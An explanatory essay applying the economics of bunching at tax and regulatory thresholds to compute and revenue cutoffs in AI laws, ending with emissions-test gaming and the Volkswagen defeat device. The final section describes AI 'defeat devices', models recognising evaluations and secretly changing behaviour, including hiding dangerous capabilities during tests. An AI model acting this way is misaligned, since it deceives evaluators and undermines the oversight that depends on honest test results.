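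An empty seat can also shift control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, before Anthropic's public offering, one of the four board seats that the Trust fills was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the others by themselves, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The seat had been empty since May, when its director resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and nothing suggests that anyone kept it empty on purpose.

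## Predicting who will stop just below a line

Once a legislature has set a cutoff, the people it applies to can change their plans to stay under it. A developer that would have trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations can stop at 10^26 and escape the duties in California, New York and Illinois. Its choice depends on whether it would lose more by taking on those duties or by using less compute. Economists have studied this comparison mainly for taxes, but the same reasoning predicts which AI developers will stop at a compute cutoff.

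### The cost of crossing and the cost of shrinking

Every developer has a size of training run that it would choose if no law depended on it. A run slightly smaller than this costs the developer little, because the last few per cent of compute add little to the model. A much smaller run costs a lot. A simple formula with this property is:

loss = $200 million × (ln(C/C*))²

Here C* is the developer's preferred amount of compute, C is the amount it uses, and ln is the natural logarithm, which measures proportional differences. A developer that trains with half its preferred compute loses about $96 million. The dollar figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

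Suppose that crossing 10^26 operations costs a developer $20 million in staff, testing, paperwork and legal risk. The developer stops at the line if the loss from shrinking is smaller than that:

$200 million × (ln(C*/10^26))² < $20 million, so C* < 10^26 × e^√(20/200) ≈ 1.37 × 10^26

Every developer whose preferred run lies between 1.00 × 10^26 and about 1.37 × 10^26 therefore stops at the line. If crossing costs only $2 million, the upper end falls to about 1.105 × 10^26.

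| Preferred run (× 10^26) | Loss from stopping at the line | If crossing costs $20 million | If crossing costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | $0.08 million | Stops | Stops |
| 1.10 | $1.8 million | Stops | Stops |
| 1.20 | $6.6 million | Stops | Crosses |
| 1.30 | $13.8 million | Stops | Crosses |
| 1.40 | $22.6 million | Crosses | Crosses |

A developer whose preferred run is just above the line loses almost nothing by shrinking it, so even very light duties will lead some developers to stop at the line. Cutting the cost of crossing by 90 per cent narrows the range of preferred run sizes that stop there by only about 70 per cent. If 30 preferred runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^26 and 10^27, about four would stop at the line when crossing costs $20 million, and about one when it costs $2 million.

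The range is also wider for a developer that can make up for lost compute with better data or distillation, because it loses less by scaling down. If the $200 million in the formula fell to $50 million, the range would extend to about 1.88 × 10^26. This case is worse for safety because the developer avoids the duties with a model nearly as capable as the one it planned.

The cost of crossing the line differs between developers. A company that already has one model above it has written its safety framework, so for the next model it pays mainly for another report, while a newcomer has to pay for the framework too. Crossing can also bring benefits. Some small businesses register voluntarily for value-added tax (VAT) because registered businesses can reclaim the tax on their purchases. A developer might likewise accept the duties because its customers want a published safety report. It has a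 reason to stop below the line only if the cost of crossing exceeds such benefits.

A kink has a milder effect. Suppose the burden started at zero at the line and rose by $20 million with each doubling of compute. Only developers whose preferred runs were between 1.00 and about 1.07 × 10^26 would stop exactly at the line. Those who preferred larger runs would cut them by about 7 per cent, leaving no empty range just above the line.

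A tax designed as a kink may still create a notch. Even when the tax is charged only on income above a threshold, anyone who crosses it takes on a fixed burden of paperwork, as Kanbur and Keen (2014) point out in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*. In Finland, this paperwork seems to matter more than the tax itself. VATT's *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small* attributes bunching below the VAT threshold to compliance costs.

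### How economists measure bunching

To count how many people have stopped below a line, an analyst must estimate what the data would have looked like without the line. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) does this for kinks in the US income tax, and *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) develops a method for notches using Pakistani tax records. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the field, reports that the approach has begun to spread well beyond taxation.

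Kleven and Waseem sort taxpayers into narrow income bands and count the people in each. They fit a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out the bands around the line, where the line has distorted the counts, and then extend the curve across that range. The excess is how far the actual count rises above the curve just below the line, and the gap is how far it falls short of the curve just above the line.

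In the earlier example, 40 companies reported revenue between $490 million and $500 million, and five reported between $500 million and $510 million. If the smooth curve predicts 20 companies in each band, the lower band has an excess of 20. The curve implies two companies for every $1 million of revenue, so 20 companies would normally fill a $10 million range. The number of companies that stopped below the line therefore equals the number that would normally have revenue between $500 million and $510 million.

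Tax economists use the width of this range to calculate an elasticity, the percentage change in income for each 1 per cent change in the share of an extra dollar that people keep. Suppose the tax on each extra dollar rises from 20 to 30 per cent at an income of $50,000, so that people keep 70 cents instead of 80, a fall of 12.5 per cent. If the people who stop at the kink would otherwise have earned up to $51,250, or 2.5 per cent more, the elasticity is 2.5 ÷ 12.5, or 0.2. Notches need a more complicated formula because the lump sum makes people move much further. Even people who respond weakly to ordinary tax rates can therefore bunch heavily at a notch, as Kleven and Waseem found in Pakistan.

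### Why some people stay just above the line

Just above a notch is a range that economists call the dominated region, where nobody should want to be. Suppose again that a safety framework costs $2 million a year and that the duty begins above $500 million in revenue. A company with revenue of $501 million is worse off than one with exactly $500 million, even if the extra $1 million is pure profit. If its profit margin is 20 per cent, the same is true up to $510 million, because the extra $10 million adds only $2 million of profit. With an income tax notch, a person in this region could work less and have more money after tax.

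Yet five companies in the example reported revenue in that range. They may not have known about the line, or may have been unable to predict their revenue closely enough to stay below it. Changing their plans may have cost more than it saved. Economists call such obstacles frictions. In Pakistan, most taxpayers in the dominated regions did not respond to the notch, and Kleven and Waseem conclude that inattention and misunderstanding of the tax were important reasons. Some companies may also have reported dishonestly. In Kanbur and Keen's model, some people who declare an income in a dominated region have already hidden part of what they earned.

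Kleven and Waseem use the people who stay in the dominated region to correct the estimate. In the company example, the curve predicted 20 companies in that region and five remained, so frictions held back 25 per cent. Dividing the $10 million range by the 75 per cent that moved gives about $13.3 million, the range that would have emptied if every company had been free to respond. The correction is probably too small, because a company further above the line gains less by moving, so even a minor obstacle can stop it. For an upper estimate, Kleven and Waseem find the point where the actual counts rejoin the smooth curve, which shows how far the most responsive people moved.

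A kink has no dominated region, so researchers can't tell from bunching there whether people respond weakly or respond strongly but are held back by frictions. The difference matters for forecasting because frictions can fade. Kleven and Waseem found that experienced taxpayers were less likely to stay in a dominated region. The first year of data under a new AI law could therefore understate how many companies will eventually stop below its lines.

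### The argument over the smooth curve

The method relies on a curve that nobody can observe. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) object that the excess depends on how far people will move and how many would have been within that distance of the line, and that a single count cannot determine both. For example, an excess of 20 companies is consistent with two companies per $1 million and moves of up to $10 million, or with one company per $1 million and moves of up to $20 million.

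Blomquist and colleagues illustrate the problem with three populations that produce the same distribution of incomes around a kink, although the most responsive has four times the elasticity of the least responsive. They accept that a spike at a kink shows that people respond, provided that preferences vary smoothly. The gap above a notch adds information about the size of the response, but the estimate depends heavily on the formula the analyst assumes for preferences.

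People can also bunch at a number for reasons unrelated to the law. Kleven and Waseem had to allow for taxpayers who reported round-number incomes. AI developers might bunch near 10^26 because they set a round budget of $100 million, or because running a cluster of a common size for three months produces about that much compute. An analyst who ignored these reasons would wrongly count such developers as avoiding the law.

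The main reply to Blomquist and colleagues is to report a range of estimates. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) agrees that the data cannot show which assumption about the hidden curve is correct, and calculates how the estimate varies under different assumptions. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, limits the possible shapes to a family that fits most published data. In a standard tax example, the resulting range is narrow enough to be informative. Goff also suggests testing the assumed shape when a government moves the line, because the data then show what the curve looks like at the old location without a line there.

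Some questions can be answered without an elasticity. The economist Moore shows that bunching at a tax bracket can help predict how revenue will change if the government moves the bracket. Frictions remain a problem for older estimates, however. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) finds in simulations that the usual methods can understate responses and make the estimates look too certain.

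Bunching is therefore better evidence that people respond to a line than of how strongly they respond. The estimate of the smooth curve is uncertain even with millions of tax returns, and it would be much more uncertain with a few dozen AI models.

### Shrinking, splitting and lying

Even a perfect count of the excess would not show how people got below the line. Satterthwaite's *On the Threshold* lists three ways businesses stay under a VAT threshold: they sell less, split one business into two, or hide some of their revenue. Each adds a case just below the line in the official data, and splitting can add two.

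An AI developer can likewise train a smaller model, share the run with a partner or under-report the compute. Only training a smaller model reduces the total compute used, and it reduces the danger only if the developer does not make up the difference in other ways.

A business can split purely on paper. In *A Fresh Look at the VAT*, Edmiston and Fox describe businesses that divide into units just below the threshold, sometimes registered in the names of different family members, so that tax officials struggle to connect them. Splitting on paper is more tempting than a genuine split because it avoids much of the cost of duplicated paperwork and lost economies of scale.

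Kanbur and Keen's model predicts who will choose to shrink and who will lie. Suppose a 20 per cent tax applies to the whole of any income above $100,000, compliance costs another $10,000, and hiding from the tax authority costs a quarter of a person's income. People with different potential incomes would then keep these amounts:

| Potential income | Shrink to the line | Hide | Comply | Best choice |
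|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | $100,000 | $82,500 | $78,000 | Shrink |
| $150,000 | $100,000 | $112,500 | $110,000 | Hide |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $225,000 | $230,000 | Comply |

People with incomes slightly above the line reduce them to get below it, because they give up little by doing so. Those further up would lose too much that way, so some hide. Those with the highest incomes comply, because the fixed cost of compliance is small compared with their income. Kanbur and Keen acknowledge that real behaviour is less orderly than this, and their model includes another group who declare an income above the line but understate it.

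For AI, the model suggests that developers planning runs slightly above 10^26 operations will mostly shrink them, while those planning runs two or three times that size would have to split or misreport them to escape the rules. Fines alone may not deter misreporting. If a large developer committed ten violations at California's maximum of $1 million each and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $1 million, while complying would cost $20 million in the earlier example. Reputational damage and the difficulty of keeping employees quiet would have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

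An investigator can tell the three responses apart by comparing the official figure with a record the company does not control. If a cloud provider's records match the developer's report, the developer has probably shrunk its run. If the records show more compute than the report, the developer has probably lied. If each report matches its own records but the related runs together exceed the line, the developer has probably split the work.

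Tax researchers make similar comparisons. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with wages reported by employers and concluded that about two-thirds of the response among wage earners was a real change in earnings. When they lack such records, researchers look at who bunches. At the first kink of a US tax credit for low-income workers, Saez found clear bunching only among the self-employed, which a simple model of tax evasion can explain.

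### Using theory to choose the number

The same costs can help a legislature decide where to put a line. Most VAT systems exempt small businesses, and *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax* (Keen and Mintz, 2004) derives a rule for how small a business should be to qualify. The rule exempts a business when its tax is worth less to the public than it costs to collect.

The simplest version includes only the government's costs. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, applies it to parcels entering New Zealand, where the tax rate was 15 per cent. If collecting the tax on a parcel costs $60, the government should exempt parcels worth less than $60 ÷ 0.15, or $400. This was the actual threshold, but Creedy doubts that collection cost $60. When the tax rate rose from 12.5 per cent in 2010, the government raised the minimum tax it would collect from $50 to $60,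 which kept the threshold at $400. If collection still cost $50, the rule would have lowered the threshold to about $333.

Keen and Mintz's rule also counts the business's costs. Suppose society values a dollar of public revenue at $1.20, the government spends $100 a year administering each business, and each business spends $500 complying. At the threshold, the value of the revenue equals everything the business gives up:

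1.2 × (tax − $100) = tax + $500, so tax = $3,100

If VAT is 15 per cent and a business adds value equal to 40 per cent of its sales, the tax is 6 per cent of sales. The threshold is then $3,100 ÷ 0.06, or about $52,000. Higher costs raise the threshold, and a greater need for public money lowers it. As Creedy stresses, the result always depends on a value judgement, which here is the $1.20.

This version assumes that businesses don't change size to escape the tax. When Keen and Mintz dropped that assumption, raising the threshold had another benefit, because businesses bunched below the old one could grow. According to Satterthwaite, their simulation with Canadian data and a 15 per cent tax gave a threshold of $101,500, compared with Canada's actual $30,000. At $101,500, more than half of businesses would have been exempt, but the rest generally produced over 90 per cent of output.

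That advantage does not carry over neatly to AI. Extra sales by a small business are normally a benefit, but extra training compute may bring both a more useful model and a more dangerous one. An AI version of the rule would also have to replace tax revenue with the harm that the duties prevent:

share of harm prevented × expected harm from a model at the line = compliance cost + oversight cost

Suppose compliance costs $20 million per model, government oversight costs $1 million, and the duties prevent 10 per cent of the expected harm. The line then belongs at the amount of compute where a model's expected harm reaches $210 million. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, that is 21 expected deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 210,000 people. If compliance cost only $2 million, the line would belong where expected harm reaches $30 million, or three expected deaths.

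To use this rule, a regulator would need to know how expected harm rises with compute and how much of that harm the duties prevent. The equivalent figures for VAT are in the tax code and businesses' accounts, but for AI both are still largely guesses. The regulator would also have to put a value on the information in reports, since even a report on a harmless model can help officials prepare for the next one. Compliance and oversight costs are easier to find, because companies and agencies can track what they spend.

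The IMF recommends a simpler method for tax authorities that lack the figures for the full rule. They can list businesses by size and calculate how much revenue each possible threshold would capture. In one country's data, lowering the threshold from 25 to 5 million units of local currency more than doubled the number of businesses covered, but raised the share of revenue captured only from 86 to 96 per cent. An AI regulator could similarly list models by compute and count how many models with worrying test results each possible cutoff would cover.

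Whichever method it uses, a regulator should allow for developers who will stop below the line. Kanbur and Keen distinguish the threshold in the law from the "effective" threshold, the lowest income on which anyone pays the tax. In the worked example with a $20 million crossing cost, the legal cutoff is 10^26 operations, but the effective one is 1.37 × 10^26. To reach every developer that would otherwise train with more than 10^26, the legislature would have to set the cutoff at about 0.73 × 10^26. Some developers planning runs between 0.73 × 10^26 and 10^26 would then shrink them as well.

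## Learning from tax brackets and company-size rules

Tax and company records let researchers test these predictions, because thousands of people or firms have figures close to the same line. The records confirm that notches cause bunching. They also show that most people facing a notch may do nothing, and that some firms that seem to have stayed small have changed only the number they report.

### Who moves and who stays put

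Between 2006 and 2009, each bracket of Pakistan's income tax for the self-employed applied one rate to a person's whole income. Someone who earned 500,001 rupees owed 12,500 rupees more in tax than someone who earned 500,000. Kleven and Waseem obtained the roughly 4 million tax returns for these years. The 2013 version of their study is a chapter of Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*.

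They found bunching below every cutoff they examined. But at the upper cutoffs, between 51 and 86 per cent of self-employed people with incomes just above the cutoff stayed there, although earning less would have left them with more money. About 90 per cent of wage earners in the same position also stayed. Without the frictions that kept people from adjusting their incomes, bunching would have been two to seven times as large for the self-employed and ten times as large for wage earners.

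The self-employed could change how much they worked or what they declared, but wage earners often had fixed contracts, and most had employers who reported their pay to the tax authority. After correcting for frictions, Kleven and Waseem estimate that the notches led self-employed people near the line to cut their reported earnings by 5 to 15 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for most wage earners.

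Among self-employed people who stayed just above a tax cutoff, 15 to 30 per cent had calculated a tax bill that did not match their declared income, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of those just below a cutoff. Another Pakistani rule taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if self-employment provided at least half of their income. A cluster of taxpayers reported exactly half, so the higher rates applied to them. They may have lacked proper records and entered the same amount for both kinds of income, or they may have tried to avoid the higher rates without realising that "at least half" included them.

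People learned slowly. The share of people in dominated regions fell over the four years, and almost everyone who started in one had left within three years, but newcomers took their place. Bunching disappeared much faster than it built up. When Pakistan replaced the notches for wage earners with kinks in 2008, bunching at the old lines was gone from that year's returns, except perhaps for a trace at 500,000 rupees, where a separate filing rule still applied. The new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching, even though some raised the tax on each extra rupee to as much as 60 per cent.

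Many British businesses take on the costs of VAT registration when they don't have to. A business must register once its annual sales pass a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014 and had reached £90,000 by 2024. *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, by Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, covers almost a million companies from 2004 to 2014. It found extra companies just below the threshold, about as many as would normally fill a £1,400 range of sales. Yet 43 per cent of all companies below the threshold had registered, and almost half of a group that had done so in 2004 were still registered and below the threshold three years later.

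The difference depends largely on a company's customers. Business customers, unlike a hairdresser's customers, can usually reclaim VAT, so their suppliers can add it to prices without losing sales. Among companies unlikely to register voluntarily, Liu and colleagues found almost three times as much bunching in the industries that sold most to consumers as in those that sold least. Bunching was also heavier in competitive industries, where raising prices is hard. In construction, 4,445 businesses had sales between £84,000 and £85,000 in 2019/20, just under the £85,000 threshold, and only 1,425 were in the next £1,000 band, according to tax authority figures reported in *The VAT cliff edge*.

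### Smaller firms or smaller reports

*Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) examined growth as well as size to test whether British firms really hold back. Growth normally slows as a firm gets bigger, so the study used the regular increases in the threshold to separate its effect from that pattern. Growth in sales began to slow about £22,000 below the threshold and fell by up to 2 or 3 percentage points, from an average of 7 per cent a year. Growth in costs also slowed, which suggests a real loss of business, because a firm that was only hiding sales would have kept buying the same supplies.

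The slowdown seems to come mainly from firms that never cross the VAT threshold. Firms that eventually crossed it showed no slowdown as they approached, although this comparison is biased because it selects firms that went on to grow. An earlier summary of the research, the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Is the VAT threshold in the UK too high?*, reports that voluntarily registered firms did not slow down.

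In a survey for the British tax authority, 20 per cent of unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted taking some action to stay below it. Of those, 47 per cent had closed the business or stopped advertising, 21 per cent had turned down work, 10 per cent had split the business, and 16 per cent had asked customers to buy the materials themselves. If a builder does a £20,000 job and the customer pays the supplier directly for £8,000 of bricks and timber, the builder's sales fall to £12,000 for the same work.

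France is the clearest case of firms changing the headcount they report without changing their actual size. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. In tax returns, far more companies report 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost the economy. They and several later researchers took the spike at 49 as a sign that firms were avoiding growth.

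In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recounted employees from social security records, which list every job, using the tax form's definition of size. The spike disappeared. The two counts differed slightly for most firms anyway, but in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found that the share of firms reporting too few employees jumped from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent at the threshold.

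Firms with 50 employees became much more likely to leave exactly one out of their reported headcount, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that each reported 49. Errors in the social security records would not produce that pattern, though they might have blurred a real spike.

A company could lie about its headcount on the tax form without incurring a tax penalty, while errors in its social security declarations could lead to heavy fines. The legal definition of size for the works council was different again. It counted part-time staff in proportion to their hours, and applying it required information that neither unions nor employees had. Unions looking for companies that ought to have a council therefore relied on the public figure from the tax form. Although that figure had little legal force, the share of companies with a council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to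 60 per cent when the declared size passed 49.

In another chapter of the thesis, Waseem finds misreporting among Pakistani companies. Most of them owed either 35 per cent of their profit or 0.5 per cent of their sales, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43 per cent of sales, so once a company's reported profit fell to that level, exaggerating its costs further saved it no tax. Companies bunched at 1.43 per cent. The bunching vanished in 2008, when the government suspended the tax on sales, and moved to 2.86 per cent in 2010, when the government doubled the rate.

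Evasion is a much better explanation than honest reporting, which would have required these companies to change their output enormously in response to a tiny incentive. The bunching was stronger among small companies and those selling to consumers, whose sales leave less of a paper trail. It was less than half as large at the new line in 2010 as at the old one, perhaps because some companies had not yet adjusted or because enforcement had improved.

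| Line | Main response | Who responded most | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani income tax brackets | Mixed; about two-thirds real among wage earners | Self-employed people | Kleven and Waseem |
| Pakistani minimum tax on companies | Mostly false reporting of costs | Small firms and retailers | Waseem |
| British VAT threshold | Mostly real, with some signs of hidden sales | Firms selling to consumers | Liu and colleagues |
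| 50 employees in France | Mostly false reporting of headcount | Firms slightly above the line | Askenazy and colleagues |

People therefore bunch at a cutoff most when they can easily control the metric. A builder can refuse a job and a French manager could leave two workers out of a headcount, but an employee whose boss reports the salary can do little. The same person or firm may also have easy control over one record and almost none over another, as the French tax and social security figures show.

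### What the lines cost

Estimates of the cost to society vary widely, partly because they assume different wage responses. In their published study, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the cost of the French rules is equivalent to that of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In an earlier version, they estimated a loss below 1 per cent of GDP if wages could adjust and above 5 per cent if wages could not fall. Workers lost most, and small firms gained. Askenazy and colleagues cite 3.4 per cent of GDP, or €92 billion in 2019, as a figure from the study.

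Askenazy and colleagues dispute that figure because it assumes that firms obey the law. A company with 55 employees can declare 49 and avoid the cost of a works council without staying small. When they compared firms above and below the threshold, and followed those that under-reported, they found signs that the rules had only a limited effect on growth. This weakens the case that the threshold held back the French economy, but it also means that many employees never got the works council they were legally entitled to.

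The British estimate is far smaller. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, put the sales lost to the VAT threshold at £350 million a year in 2023, according to the Tax Foundation. This figure covers only the business that firms turn away to stay below the threshold, whereas the French estimate also includes the burden on every firm above the French threshold.

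A threshold can still have a large effect on the firms near it. *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Pakistan raised its VAT threshold from 5 million to 10 million rupees, firms that the old threshold had held back increased their revenue by about 38 per cent and their costs by about 21 per cent. The rise in costs suggests that much of the growth was real, though the larger rise in revenue might include sales that firms had previously hidden.

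American stock-market rules produce bunching among much larger companies with professional accountants. Many disclosure and governance duties begin when a company's public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not own, passes a cutoff such as $75 million. A company can hold its float down by issuing fewer shares or leaving more of them with insiders. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found bunching below several of these cutoffs and used it to infer what companies would give up to avoid the duties. It estimated the total cost at 4.1 per cent of market value for the median listed company, but concluded that the rules explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies in the United States.

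A cutoff can also cause harm because authorities pay less attention to what falls below it. American companies must notify the government before a merger if the deal is large enough, and in 2001 Congress raised the main threshold to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that antitrust action against the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply among them. Mergers that harmed competition were still illegal, so removing the duty to report was enough to change which deals companies made.

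### What this implies for a $500 million revenue line

The incentive to stay below the $500 million line in the state AI laws is weaker than the incentives in these studies. If a safety framework costs $2 million a year, the figure used earlier, crossing the line costs a developer 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The Pakistani notches for the self-employed cost 2.5 per cent of income, and most people near them did not respond. If a British business with £90,000 in takings cannot raise its prices, it could owe £15,000 in VAT, or one-sixth of its takings, minus the VAT it reclaims on supplies. However, an AI developer has lawyers and accountants, so it is much less likely than a Pakistani shopkeeper to overlook the line.

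Growth further weakens the incentive to stay under the threshold. A developer whose revenue is set to grow from $300 million to $900 million would have to give up $400 million in sales to stay at $500 million. At a 20 per cent profit margin, it would lose $80 million in profit to save $2 million. Investors also reward fast revenue growth, so many start-ups would rather report higher revenue. They are more like the British firms that register for VAT voluntarily than the builders who turn down work to avoid registering.

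The incentive is stronger for a developer that expects to finish the year with $505 million in revenue. It could delay a $6 million contract from December to January and postpone the heavier duties by a year, at almost no cost. It could also copy the builders who ask customers to buy their own materials. Suppose a developer charges customers $700 million for access to a model, and $250 million of that pays for rented computing. If the customers rent the computing directly from a cloud company, the developer's revenue falls to $450 million, though use of the model is unchanged. Splitting the company in two would not work as easily as it does for a small British business, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

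A private American company does not normally have to publish its revenue, so employees and outside groups may have only the company's word that it is below $500 million. If officials enforcing the state AI laws also rely on that figure, misreporting could carry as little risk as it did on the French tax form. Misreporting would be riskier if officials checked the figure against audited accounts, because misleading investors or auditors can bring much heavier penalties than the AI laws do.

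Estimates of how many firms bunch just below tax and company-size thresholds do not carry over to the $500 million revenue line for AI developers. The heavier duties apply only to developers that have also passed 10^26 operations, and most of these earn far more than $500 million. With so few developers near the line, one company's decision could change the whole result. If four developers finished a year within $50 million of the line, and each was equally likely to land on either side, all four would fall below it by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

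The French and British cost estimates do not apply to the AI threshold either, because they add up small losses across thousands of ordinary businesses, while the main danger with AI is that a single capable developer escapes scrutiny. Wollmann's result is a more useful warning, for example to a legislature thinking of raising the revenue threshold from $500 million to $1 billion. The legislature should ask what developers between those two figures would do differently once they no longer had to publish a framework, even if none of them had ever held back sales to avoid publishing one.

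## Learning from emissions and fuel-economy limits

A company near a revenue cutoff can change its sales or its accounts. A car maker near a fuel-economy or emissions limit has more options, because regulators judge its cars by a test. It can improve the car slightly, change a feature that determines which limit applies, or prepare the car to do better in the test than on the road. Some cities facing air-quality targets have even tampered with the readings.

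### Crossing a line by a tenth of a mile

The US gas guzzler tax is $1,000 on a car rated just below 22.5 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. Fuel-economy labels create similar cutoffs because they round to whole numbers, so 29.5 appears as 30 and 29.4 as 29. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that car makers controlled their ratings precisely enough to end up just on the favourable side of both kinds of cutoff.

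Improving a car from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 30 gallons of fuel over 150,000 miles and avoids the $1,000 tax. Improving one from 20.6 to 21.4 saves about 270 gallons but leaves the tax unchanged, because both ratings are in the same bracket. The notches therefore encourage engineers to work on cars that are already close to a line, even when improving other cars would save more fuel.

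### Heavier cars for looser limits

Japan sets fuel-economy targets that drop in steps as cars get heavier. Until 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. A company had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so adding a few kilograms to one model could lower the company's average target.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, counted the car models in each 10 kg band and compared the counts with a smooth curve, as tax economists do with incomes. At every line in this table, they found more than twice as many models as the curve predicted:

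| Weight line | Target just below the line (km per litre) | Target at the line (km per litre) | Models at the line, compared with the curve | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 | 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13.0 | 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

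Car makers made about 10 per cent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. The clusters moved to the new lines when the government changed the steps in 2009, so they did not simply reflect a preference for certain weights.

These changes worked against the purpose of the rule, since heavier cars burn more fuel. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight causes 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

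Weight-based targets are meant to avoid imposing much higher costs on companies that make large cars. A single target for all cars would cost more than the weight-based system if each company had to meet it alone. But if companies that beat the target could sell credits to those that missed it, the weight-based system would cost twice as much as the single target, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018).

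The EU's one-third rule for deciding when a company that modifies an AI model becomes a provider has the same weakness, because the limit rises with the original model's training compute. Suppose a company plans a modification that takes 0.4 × 10^25 operations. If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, the limit is 0.33 × 10^25 and the modification exceeds it. If the original took 1.3 × 10^25, the limit is 0.43 × 10^25 and the same modification falls below it. The company therefore has a reason to start from a larger and probably more capable model.

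### Performing for the test

A car maker can also lower a car's official fuel use without reducing the fuel it uses on the road. It might tune the engine for the speeds used in the laboratory test, or test the car with tyres that roll more easily than the ones most buyers will use.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found "startling increases" in such gaming of the EU's carbon ratings for cars. They also found that buyers gained from it on balance, even when they believed the false ratings, because car makers passed on much of their savings in lower prices.

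Suppose that meeting a strict limit honestly would add €1,200 to a car's price and save the buyer €800 in fuel. If the company instead meets the limit only on paper, for €50, and passes on the full saving, the car is €1,150 cheaper. The buyer pays €800 more for fuel but is still €350 better off than with honest compliance. If a looser limit cost only €600 to meet honestly and saved the same amount of fuel, meeting it on paper for €50 would leave the buyer €250 worse off.

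False ratings also lead some people to choose the wrong car. In a summary of their earlier draft, Reynaert and Sallee put that harm at about a tenth of the price effect under many plausible assumptions. Their result concerns buyers, but a carbon limit is meant to protect everyone else from the emissions. Similarly, if an AI developer gamed a safety test, its customers might pay less while other people bore the added risk.

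Strict limits also increase how much a company loses by staying honest when its rivals cheat, and how much it gains by being the only one to cheat. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that an emissions policy roughly triples what a company gains if it alone games its ratings.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and adjusted the engine to emit less nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs. On the road, the software used settings that let emissions rise well above the legal limit. Regulators ran the tests indoors on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds and did not need to steer. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, explains that such software typically looks for the steering and timing patterns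 of a test.

The fraud came to light because researchers measured the cars' emissions outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The university's 2014 report showed that two Volkswagen models emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

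Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but California's regulator found that emissions remained too high. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation in September 2015, and Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion that included buying back cars.

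The law already defined such software as a "defeat device" and had banned it for decades. Ferrara applies the term to AI systems that meet three conditions: something in the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, the system secretly changes its behaviour in response, and the change improves its test result. A model that openly refuses a dangerous question does not qualify, because the tester can see the refusal.

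In one of Ferrara's examples, Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" in April 2025 to LMArena, a public ranking based on users' comparisons of answers, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and changed the policy. The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect, since the word "Experimental" was at least a hint that the two versions might differ.

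An AI model might also learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Ferrara cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from ordinary use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test does no harm by itself, but it meets the first of Ferrara's three conditions. A low score is the favourable result on a test for dangerous abilities, so a model that changed its behaviour during the test to get one would hide what it can do.

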